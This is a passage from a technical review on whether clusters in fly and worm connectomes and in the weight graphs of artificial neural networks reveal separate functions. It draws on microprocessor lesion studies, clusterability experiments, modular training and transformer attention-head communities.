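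The visual signals came from a model of the fly's wiring, but training determined how they affected the flight. The experiment left out the fly's own pathway from these neurons through the central brain and nerve cord to the wing muscles. It therefore shows that the predicted signals contain useful information for steering, but not that the connectome produces flight. A trained controller might do equally well with signals from scrambled wiring.

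Publicity about "uploaded" flies goes much further than any of these results. An upload would normally mean a copy of a particular animal, including what it has learned and its current state. Shiu and colleagues do not claim this in their peer-reviewed *Nature* paper. Their simulated neurons start out silent and do not learn, and the model's successful predictions concern feeding and grooming. The map stops at the neck, so the simulation cannot trace most movements to the muscles.

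A convincing body simulation would have to use the wiring from senses to muscles, with as little training as possible, and predict what happens when experimenters silence particular neurons. Researchers can try this with BANC and the male map, which include the nerve cord. Lifelike movement alone would be weak evidence, because programmers can train a simulated body to walk or fly without a connectome.

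### Whether the precise wiring matters

The models differ considerably in what they add to the wiring:

| Model | Wiring | Signs | Use of cell types | Training task | Recordings used to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Whole brain | Yes | None in the simulation; all neurons work alike | None | Earlier measurements of cell properties; one value tuned to MN9 |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Part of the optic lobe | Yes | Neurons of a type share properties | Detecting motion | None of neural activity |
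| Liew and colleagues | Whole brain | Yes | To choose inputs and group results | None | Responses of L1 to L3 |
| Xie and colleagues | Whole brain | Yes | To choose inputs and group results | None for vision; flying for the body | Output shaped to resemble recordings |

None of these models uses communities. Shiu and colleagues came closest when they clustered taste neurons by their partners to confirm which ones sense sugar and which sense water.

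A model can also predict activity without a map of synapses. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024) describes a network with one unit for each of several types of visual neuron. The researchers trained it on the courtship behaviour of male flies, including flies in which they had silenced particular types. Its predictions largely matched recordings from the five types they tested, although the training data included no neural activity. Matching recordings is therefore not enough to show that a model's predictions depend on the connectome. To test that, researchers have to change the model's wiring and see whether the predictions get worse.

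Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights while keeping their overall distribution. Sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring but in only one of 100 with shuffled weights. This rules out the possibility that any network with the same overall distribution of weights would produce the response. However, the shuffle destroys almost all of the brain's organisation, including the strong connections typical of particular cell types. The researchers had also tuned the strength of a synapse for the real wiring, so a fair comparison would retune it for each shuffled version. The test also covers only one output, not the 164 predictions.

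Lappalainen and colleagues' tests are more informative about which details matter, because they removed one kind of measurement at a time and retrained the models. They found that direction sensitivity depends on connections between individual cells, and that preferred direction depends on both those connections and synapse counts. Liew and colleagues' control reveals little about the wiring because they shuffled the neurons' preferred angles after the simulation. This tests whether similar preferences cluster in space, but not which connections produce them.

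Researchers could use a similar test to measure how much communities explain. They would shuffle connections while preserving each neuron's sign, its number of inputs and outputs, and the total number of synapses between every two communities. If Shiu and colleagues' model still predicted feeding and grooming after retuning, the communities would contain most of the information it needs. A second version could preserve the connections between cell types instead. Results from the visual system suggest that both versions would lose information needed to predict responses to motion, because even knowing which of the 64 types connect was not enough to predict which direction of motion a T4 cell responds to.

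## Clustering a microprocessor and artificial networks, where the mechanism can be checked

Nobody fully understands how any animal's brain works, so researchers can check communities only against the few functions that experiments have established. Engineered systems are easier to test because their wiring diagrams are complete and an experimenter can remove any part and put it back. Textbooks also explain how a computer chip works. An artificial neural network falls between a chip and a brain because its connections are all known but come from training rather than a designer's plan.

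### A chip with a complete connectome

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari games. Other researchers had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from this map runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as three behaviours.

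The chip made a good test because, as Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*), "we understand it on every level". It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. A successful analysis should recover at least some of these parts and how they work together.

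Jonas and Kording first fitted a distance-adjusted stochastic block model to the region that contains three of the registers. Each transistor has three terminals, so they used six connection matrices, one for each ordered pair of terminals. The model sorted the transistors into types with similar connections. One type stores information in step with the chip's clock, two mostly invert signals, and another controls how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

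These types have different roles, so the wiring was informative. But Jonas and Kording point out that the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and that the types do not explain how the chip carries out an instruction. We can know that a transistor belongs to an inverter, for example, without knowing which calculation uses the inverted signal.

This was only a partial test of clustering. Within one region, the block model grouped transistors with similar partners, but the study did not look for densely connected groups across the whole chip. Someone could use the same map to find such groups. They could then use the adjusted Rand index to compare the groups with the chip's actual decoder, registers and arithmetic unit, which are more reliable labels than those available for any animal connectome.

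### What lesions and recordings found

Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing them to stay on, then checked whether each of three games could still draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect.

None of the 186 transistors is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". If only Donkey Kong had to add two numbers before drawing its first frame, breaking the adder would stop only that game, even though the adder's function isn't specific to it. The laser experiments on the worm's touch circuit were easier to interpret because they tested one simple response and followed known connections from sensor to muscle, whereas starting a game uses much of the chip at once.

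Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, but the ones Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging the activity within regions produced rhythms like those recorded from brains, but these rhythms were by-products of the calculation.

Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the reverse effect in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some followed the clock and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real signals but reveal little about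 how the chip processes information.

### Objections to the microprocessor study

Tyler Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* calls the study controversial. Jonas and Kording themselves raise an obvious objection, that a processor is not a brain. Neurons typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than transistors, work with far more parallelism and are the product of evolution. Failure on the chip therefore doesn't prove that the same methods will fail on a fly. But the chip is in many ways easier to analyze, because it has no noise and the data are complete, so its differences from a brain don't excuse the methods' failure.

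A second objection is that better experiments might have succeeded. Jonas and Kording suggest disabling transistors while the chip repeats a single mathematical operation. The online course neuro4ml suggests studying the chip only while a player tries to move left. It also suggests removing several parts at once, as Emmons recommended for the worm's DVC and PVT neurons.

Theory would also help. Jonas and Kording write that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. Researchers studying the fly's compass had a theory of what to look for. The chip study is thus stronger evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against using wiring diagrams. Its simulation depended on the wiring diagram and on knowledge of how each transistor responds to its inputs.

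### Measuring clusters in trained weights

An artificial neural network has layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are accurate. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues investigated whether the trained weights divide into clusters.

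They turned each network into an undirected graph, using the absolute value of each weight and so ignoring its sign. They scored a division with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ_S cut(S)/vol(S)

where the sum runs over the groups. For each group S, cut(S) is the total weight of the edges that leave it, and vol(S) is the summed weighted degree of its neurons. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. For the two triangles used earlier, it is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary, which is 14% for the triangles.

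Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters with spectral clustering, the method used to find BANC's 13 networks. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled version. This null model keeps the layers and the weight values but changes which neurons each weight connects.

Filan and colleagues tested two kinds of network that classify images. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, and they counted each filter's output, called a channel, as one node. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or with an L1 or L2 penalty on the size of the weights. They measured each network before and after pruning, which removed 90% of its weights during further training.

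The table shows how many networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled versions. The MLPs and small CNNs learned to classify handwritten digits or items of clothing, and the VGG networks, which are deeper CNNs, classified small photographs.

| Network | Dropout or penalty | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MLP | Dropout | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
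| MLP | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MLP | L2 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small CNN | None | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small CNN | Dropout | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small CNN | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small CNN | L2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG | None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Dropout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG | L1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | L2 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Dropout and L2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

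Only 70 of these 210 results, a third, beat every shuffle, although Filan and colleagues call clusterability "a common phenomenon". Dropout and pruning together consistently helped in MLPs and VGG networks but not in small CNNs. The broadest support for that claim comes from six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each beat at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions.

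### How separate the clusters are

Clusters can beat the shuffled versions and still be poorly separated. The pruned digit MLPs trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 8.35, compared with 9.25 for their shuffled versions. With 12 clusters, that means about 70% of a typical cluster's connection weight crosses its boundary, compared with 77% in the shuffled versions. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, the shares are 34.4% when trained and 34.9% when shuffled. That difference is statistically significant but too small to suggest that training divided the network into separate parts.

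Much of the effect of pruning comes from having fewer connections. In the MLPs with dropout, pruning lowered the n-cut from 9.97 to 8.35, but it also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled versions from 10.30 to 9.25.

The shuffle is a weaker null model than those normally used for connectomes, because it does not preserve the number of connections each neuron has. Filan and colleagues partly addressed this by shuffling only the nonzero weights in some pruned MLPs, which leaves the pattern of connections unchanged. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled versions. The results for networks with an L1 penalty are harder to interpret, because some of their shuffled versions had very low n-cuts. These shuffled graphs may contain a few small groups that are almost disconnected from the rest, which would lower the n-cut without dividing most of the network.

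Better evidence that clusters are connected with learning comes from MLPs trained on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none of the 20 pruned networks was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, so training alone did not produce the clusters. With 3,000 images and longer training, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than their shuffled versions.

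Filan and colleagues also tested which tasks encourage clustering. They trained MLPs on pairs of images placed side by side. When the answer was the last digit of the sum of the two images' labels, all 20 results showed more clustering than every shuffle. When both images had the same label and the answer was that label, 13 of 20 did. This fits the idea that networks process the two halves separately when the task calls for it. However, training on a mix of two unrelated sets of images did not give lower n-cuts than training on either set alone. Lower n-cuts would be expected if the network developed a separate cluster for each set.

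A low n-cut can also come from the starting weights. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues gave neurons random tags before training and strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag. After pruning, the digit MLPs had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, and almost the same accuracy (98.3% compared with 98.4%). The clusters may follow the random tags, so their low n-cut is not evidence that each has its own function.

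### Testing whether clusters have separate jobs

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters' functions more directly. They grouped the neurons in image-classifying networks by weights or by correlations in activity, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each part with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

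They tested groups of neurons for two properties, importance and coherence. A group is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy more than removing a random group does. It is coherent if its neurons seem to respond to related things. To test coherence, they checked whether removing the group lowered accuracy on some classes of image much more than on others. They also generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible and measured how strongly the group responded.

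To summarise the size of the effect, Hod and colleagues averaged 2x/(x + μ) over the groups, where x is a group's score and μ is the average score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference from random groups, and a higher value means more importance or coherence. These are the results for clusters based only on weights across the whole network:

| Network | Loss of accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to generated image |
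|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, small photographs | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

The 1.21 for VGG-16 means that removing a typical cluster did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random group. In the VGG network for small photographs, removing a typical cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group. But when Hod and colleagues ranked each cluster against its 19 random counterparts, an unusually large number came near the top, even in networks where the average was below 1, so a few clusters were especially important although the typical one was not.

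The results for coherence are weaker. Removing a cluster harmed performance more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did, so the clusters do not seem to specialise in particular classes. They could specialise in features that many classes share, such as edges or colours, and the generated images were meant to test for this. But for clusters based only on weights, the responses to those images were close to the random baseline.

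The highest image scores, 1.33 and 1.38, came from clusters based on activity in the VGG network for small photographs. This is partly due to the method, since neurons that tend to be active together are likely to respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between clustering by weights and by activity, but clustering by activity did much better on this test in this network.

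They recommend clustering as a way to screen a network for groups worth studying, and acknowledge that their tests do not identify what any group does. Clustering would be useful for screening only if it found such groups with less work than simpler methods, such as removing random groups and studying those whose removal causes the most damage.

### Training a network to form clusters

Training can also reward separation between clusters, which ordinary training may leave heavily connected. Filan and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with a penalty on eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, which are low when a graph is easy to divide. With the penalty, the average n-cut after pruning fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions rose from four to seven out of ten. Accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%.

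Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, penalised long connections instead. They gave each neuron a position and trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

where d is the length of a connection, w is its weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method penalises biases too. During training, it also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer when this shortens the connections, which does not change the network's output.

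They tested the method on problems with known structure. They trained one network to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The two formulas share no inputs, and training produced two separate modules, one for each formula. This is a rare case in which the modules match a structure known in advance, although the penalty on long connections helped create them.

Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. But a vote among three reliable modules should still give the right answer after one is removed, so each module probably supplies information that the others lack. Under either explanation, the modules contribute to the same answer, so modules that are separate in the wiring don't necessarily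 perform different tasks.

The modules also varied between training runs. Randomly changing the starting weights by about one millionth noticeably altered the connections between the later layers, although the modules stayed mostly in the same positions. Researchers can therefore repeat the training to see which modules recur, just as they look for the same cell types in a second fly.

The method only slightly reduced classification accuracy, which fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three simpler tasks. On problems that required a numerical answer, the error rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11 but remained low. Liu and colleagues judged interpretability mainly by looking at diagrams of the networks, and did not measure whether people could understand or predict the networks better. They say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales. *Inducing, Detecting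 and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in already trained networks were highly "enmeshed". This is compatible with Filan and colleagues' seemingly opposite conclusion, because a network's weights can be easier to divide into clusters than the same weights shuffled, even when most of a cluster's connections lead outside it.

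Golechha and colleagues therefore added a "clusterability loss" that discourages connections between clusters. They used automated methods to find the network's circuits, the sets of parts it relies on for particular outputs. Training with the new loss gave smaller circuits that did not overlap. Circuit size is a more objective measure than a diagram's appearance, and a smaller circuit leaves less to inspect. But discouraging connections between clusters is bound to produce some separation, and even a small circuit can be hard to explain. A stronger test would ask people to predict how the network will behave when they change one cluster.

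### Communities in transformers

Most of these networks are small image classifiers, whereas current language models are transformers, whose attention heads move information between words or parts of words. Recent studies have looked for communities in transformers, but not all of these studies cluster the weights.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), an earlier test with a partly known answer, searched for modules in a graph of interactions between features inside small models. The researchers knew that each model used a few separate frequencies in its calculations and hoped to find a module for each. This worked "sometimes but not reliably". Their clearest example was hand-picked and required setting the resolution parameter, γ, to 0.5 instead of the usual 1.

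*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It links two heads if the analysis selects at least one of three possible communication channels between them. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 links. The Louvain algorithm divided it into five communities, with a modularity Q of 0.283.

That score is weak evidence of real communities, because Guimerà and colleagues' formula, described earlier, gives about 0.27 for a random graph with the same numbers of nodes and links. The comparison is approximate because the formula ignores link weights. The consistency of the result is more encouraging, since the main division had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84, and a minimum of 0.67, with the divisions from nine other random starts.

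The communities also match some known functions. GPT-2 has five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help repeat whatever followed it. All five were in the same community in every run. If they were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, all five would be together in a single run about 0.2% of the time. A fairer comparison would pick random heads from the induction heads' layers, because heads in similar positions may have similar links for other reasons.

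Three other heads, called name movers, help the model work out which person a sentence refers to. Two of them were always in the same community as the induction heads, and the third never was. As with the worm's touch circuit, the community combines parts with different jobs and leaves out a related part, here the third name mover.

Other studies of transformers cluster different things. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links units whose activity is correlated across 1,000 samples, so its communities reflect functional connectivity more than wiring. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) clusters a network of larger modules within language models. It combines the results of 100 Louvain runs, which makes the groups more stable but does not show that they have separate functions.

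The evidence for clusters in raw weights therefore comes mainly from image networks, and none of these transformer studies shows that clustering a large language model's weights finds parts with separate jobs. Hod and colleagues' removal test could be adapted to GPT-2 by switching off the attention heads in one community and checking whether the model loses a particular ability, such as repeating a sequence it has seen, while keeping others. Researchers would need to compare the result with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

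## Where the comparison between connectomes and AI weight graphs holds and fails

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes it as proposing "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems". The comparison is reasonable, since connectomes and weight graphs both list units and the links between them. But the two kinds of graph differ in ways that matter for clustering:

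| | Connectome | Weight graph | Effect on clustering in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons of recurring types | Neurons that may each respond to several unrelated things | Less informative |
| Strength and sign of links | Estimated from synapse counts and likely transmitters | Known exactly | More informative |
| Scale of links | Set by the tissue | Partly arbitrary | Less informative unless corrected |
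| Signals outside the graph | Neuropeptides and hormones | None | More informative |
| Routes | Change with the animal's state | Change with every input in a transformer | Less informative |
| Cost of a link | Rises with length | Usually the same for any two units | Fewer clusters, but not due to short wires |
| Experiments | Slow and limited | Fast and possible on every unit | Easier to check |

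### Neurons without types

Fly researchers can find the same cell type in many animals and combine what they learn about it. Artificial neurons have no comparable identity across networks. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. Neuron 17 in one trained network therefore need not match neuron 17 in another.

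The same computation may recur even when the neurons performing it differ. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the parts that carry it out change. To find out whether a cluster recurs, researchers should therefore compare what clusters do as well as how they are wired.

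A single artificial neuron can also respond to many unrelated features, in which case *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls it polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that one possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, so the features interfere with one another.

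Most community-detection methods put each neuron in one group, which makes little sense if the neuron helps with several unrelated tasks. This problem also arises in brains. The fly's Mi4 neurons have strong partners in two visual subsystems. Hu and colleagues describe work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task information after excluding the neurons selective for it. Clustering links instead of neurons, as bimodularity does, would at least let one neuron belong to several groups.

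### Exact weights with an arbitrary scale

AI researchers know the size and sign of every weight in a network. Connectome researchers have to infer signs from neurotransmitters, and they can lose synapses on neuron fragments that the reconstruction fails to attach to a cell. Neuropeptides also carry signals outside the worm's synapses, while an AI network has no signals outside its connections. Clusters should therefore be more informative in AI weight graphs, although studies that use absolute weights discard the signs.

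However, a weight's size can be partly arbitrary. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a ReLU neuron, h, has one incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and one outgoing weight of 1. If its input is 3, its total is 3 − 1 = 2, and the next neuron receives 2.

Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by 10 changes the total to 30 − 10 = 20. If the outgoing weight is also divided by 10, the next neuron still receives 20 × 0.1 = 2. If the input is 0.5, the total is negative in both versions, so the next neuron receives 0. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general rule that any positive factor leaves the network's function unchanged and that each hidden neuron can have its own factor.

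The rescaling does change the weight graph. Suppose h is in the middle of a chain, u1 → u2 → h → v1 → v2, and every weight starts at 1. The table compares two ways to divide the chain, before and after rescaling h:

| Weights along the chain | Group that contains h | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | {u1, u2, h} | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | {h, v1, v2} | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 1, 10, 0.1, 1 | {u1, u2, h} | 0.15 | 0.05 |
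| 1, 10, 0.1, 1 | {h, v1, v2} | −0.33 | 1.65 |

At first, h fits equally well with either end. After the rescaling, it clearly belongs with u1 and u2, and the chain appears to divide ten times more cleanly when measured by the n-cut, even though the network still computes the same function. Rescaling by a factor of 0.1 would have grouped h with v1 and v2 instead.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) calls such freedoms "superfluous" and argues that ideally they should not affect the tools researchers use. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder neurons ranked by how much their activity varies. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights prevents this.

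Clustering needs a similar correction. One option is to set each link's strength to the share of the receiving neuron's input that it typically carries, much as BANC's influence score does with synapses. Researchers would multiply the size of each incoming weight by the sender's typical activity, then divide by the sum of these products across all the receiver's inputs. The multiplication cancels any rescaling of the sender, and the division cancels any rescaling of the receiver. The graph then depends on recorded activity as well as weights, but activity is easy to record in AI.

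The problem may be milder in practice than in the example, because training influences the scales. An L2 penalty grows with the sum of squared weights, so it discourages very uneven scales. Rescaling h raises the sum for its two weights from 2 to 100.01. However, *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling also changes how fast a neuron's incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones, so two networks that start with the same function can develop differently.

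### Routes that depend on the input

In transformers, it is harder to say which parts are connected. For each word or part of a word, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this lets any layer pass information to any later one. The paper calculates "virtual weights" between two layers by multiplying the weights the earlier layer uses to write to the stream by those the later layer uses to read from it.

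GPT-2 has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, which gives 9,504 pairs in which one head could send information directly to a later one. Because almost any link is possible, communities have to come from differences in connection strength, as they do among the areas of mammalian cortex. Such communities may still exist, because a head often uses only 64 or 128 dimensions of the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily use separate dimensions and not interact.

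The individual dimensions of the residual stream are a poor choice of nodes, because researchers can rotate the stream, along with the weights that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose head P writes only to dimension 1, which head R reads, and head Q writes only to dimension 2, which head S reads. The graph has two separate groups. After a 45° rotation, each head uses both dimensions, with weights of 0.71 or −0.71, and the groups disappear. The virtual weight between two heads, which is found by multiplying their weights in each dimension and adding the results, doesn't change. It is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from P to R and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 from P to S. A graph of virtual weights between heads therefore avoids the problem.

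A graph of an AI model's weights does not show how much information an attention head takes from each word, because that changes with the input. The head scores each available word and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If two words score 2 and 0, the head takes 88% of its information from the first and 12% from the second. In another sentence the scores may be reversed, and the head will take most of its information from the second word, although its weights are the same.

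Elhage and colleagues separate the weights that determine which words an attention head takes information from and those that determine how it uses that information. A weight graph can represent the effect of the weights that use the information fairly well, but for the selection of words it contains only a rule whose result depends on the text. The crab's stomach ganglion also changes its active routes without forming new connections, but a transformer recalculates its routes for every word.

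A single clustering of a transformer's weights is less informative because its attention shares change with the input. Researchers can record these shares exactly, so they could build a graph for each kind of input and check which groups persist. Averaging over all inputs might hide groups that work together only on some tasks.

### Why brains have modules and ordinary training may not

Brains use energy and material to build and maintain connections, and longer connections need more of both. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether selection to reduce these demands can produce modules. They simulated the evolution of small networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. In one set of 50 trials, selection favoured only accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured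 a smaller sum of squared connection lengths.

| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy only | Accuracy and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks whose best division separates left inputs from right | 0% | 56% |
| Networks with one node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The last two rows matter more than the rise in Q because they concern what the networks do. Modular networks also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues changed the question to whether either half contained a pattern, networks with a connection cost typically solved it in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

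But connection costs also raised modularity on a task that needed information from all eight pixels and could not be divided into separate jobs. A high Q can therefore result from using fewer connections, even when the task has no separate parts. Clune and colleagues also found accurate networks with little modularity, which helps explain why selecting for accuracy alone did not produce modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that connection costs also led to hierarchy, which did not evolve without them even when the task was hierarchical.

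Achterberg and colleagues got a related result in 2023 by training networks instead of evolving them. They placed the units of a recurrent network in three-dimensional space and made communication depend on the layout. As the networks learned a simple task, they became modular and small-world, like primate cortex. Small-world networks combine tight local groups with short routes between distant units.

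A later study, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, trained networks with the real layout of brain regions. Of the networks it compared, only those with a spatial layout predicted activity in human brain scans, and their success depended on the regions being in the right places. This supports the idea that space shapes both wiring and activity in the brain, but it does not show that each module has a separate job.

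Ordinary AI training lacks this pressure. It rewards correct answers, and hidden neurons usually have no position, so no connection is penalized for its length. Penalties on weights discourage large weights wherever they are. Such penalties might still encourage modules, since Clune and colleagues got similar results when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length. However, none of the networks Filan and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, so discouraging connections doesn't always make a network more clustered.

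In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the distance penalty described earlier to a recurrent network that learned 20 simple cognitive tasks. They placed its 400 hidden neurons on a grid and identified groups with similar functions. With the distance penalty, neurons in the same group ended up closer together than they did in 10,000 shuffles of the important neurons. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, they were about as close together as in the shuffled versions.

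In the comparison networks, which had no distance penalty, a neuron's position on the grid had no effect on training, so there was no reason to expect neighbours to share a function. The result shows that the penalty can bring functional groups together in space, but not that ordinary networks lack groups in their weights.

In cortex, short axons alone can produce much of the apparent clustering. A weight graph without distances has the advantage of ruling out this explanation, so any clustering stronger than a good null model predicts must have another cause. That cause may be the task, but it may also be the starting weights or the network's design.

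### Experiments on every part

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the advantages of studying them instead of brains. The first is that researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs. Researchers can also remove parts of a network or use activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy one part's activity from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes.

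*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that neuroscientists came to study behaviour, wiring, population activity and single-neuron activity together. AI researchers can measure all four in the same network, so they do not have to rely on wiring alone. In the worm, by contrast, the wiring and signalling data came from different animals.

Interventions can still be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds recover after the region is permanently destroyed. Sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so it does not isolate the region's own function. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts sometimes compensate for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with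 the input.

Removing two clusters from an AI system separately and then together could reveal backup arrangements that single removals would miss. An experiment on mice suggests this approach. Each half of the brain has an area that stays active while a mouse prepares a movement. After researchers briefly silenced one of these areas, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the preparation period ended. This showed that each half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

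### Two ways to read the biological record

Research on worms and flies gives good reason not to expect clusters in a connectome to reveal mechanisms. The clusters often match known anatomy, but researchers explained the worm's touch response and the fly's compass by studying individual identified cells. Two small studies of artificial networks support this caution, and they are useful tests because the researchers controlled the wiring and knew the subtasks.

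Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two densely connected modules of 100 neurons each. Each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and signal to the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

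Béna and Goodman varied the share of possible links between the modules, p, which sets the modularity:

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

Modularity, Q, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules have no links between them. Specialisation was measured in three ways, one of which tested how well a module's output could identify each digit. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible links between modules exist, there was little or no specialisation. By two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible links exist.

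They warn against inferring functional modules from a moderately modular connectome. The exact threshold does not apply to the worm, because its Q of 0.49 comes from six communities. The maximum Q is 0.83 for six groups of equal size, compared with 0.5 for two.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that modules specialised more when they had few neurons or few links between them, and less when the two digits were often the same. Specialisation also changed over time within a single run. A cluster's function may therefore depend on the network's spare capacity and on when researchers measure that function.

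Béna and Goodman fixed the modules before training, whereas clustering looks for groups that form during training. This limits what their experiments can show about AI, because groups that form during training might follow a network's functions more closely than groups imposed on it.

AI researchers have reason for optimism because they avoid the missing data that causes many problems in connectomics. They can test thousands of clusters automatically, so clustering could serve as a screen, as Hod and colleagues recommend, even if only one cluster in ten had a distinct function. They can also retrain a network to make its clusters more separate, which nobody can do with a brain.

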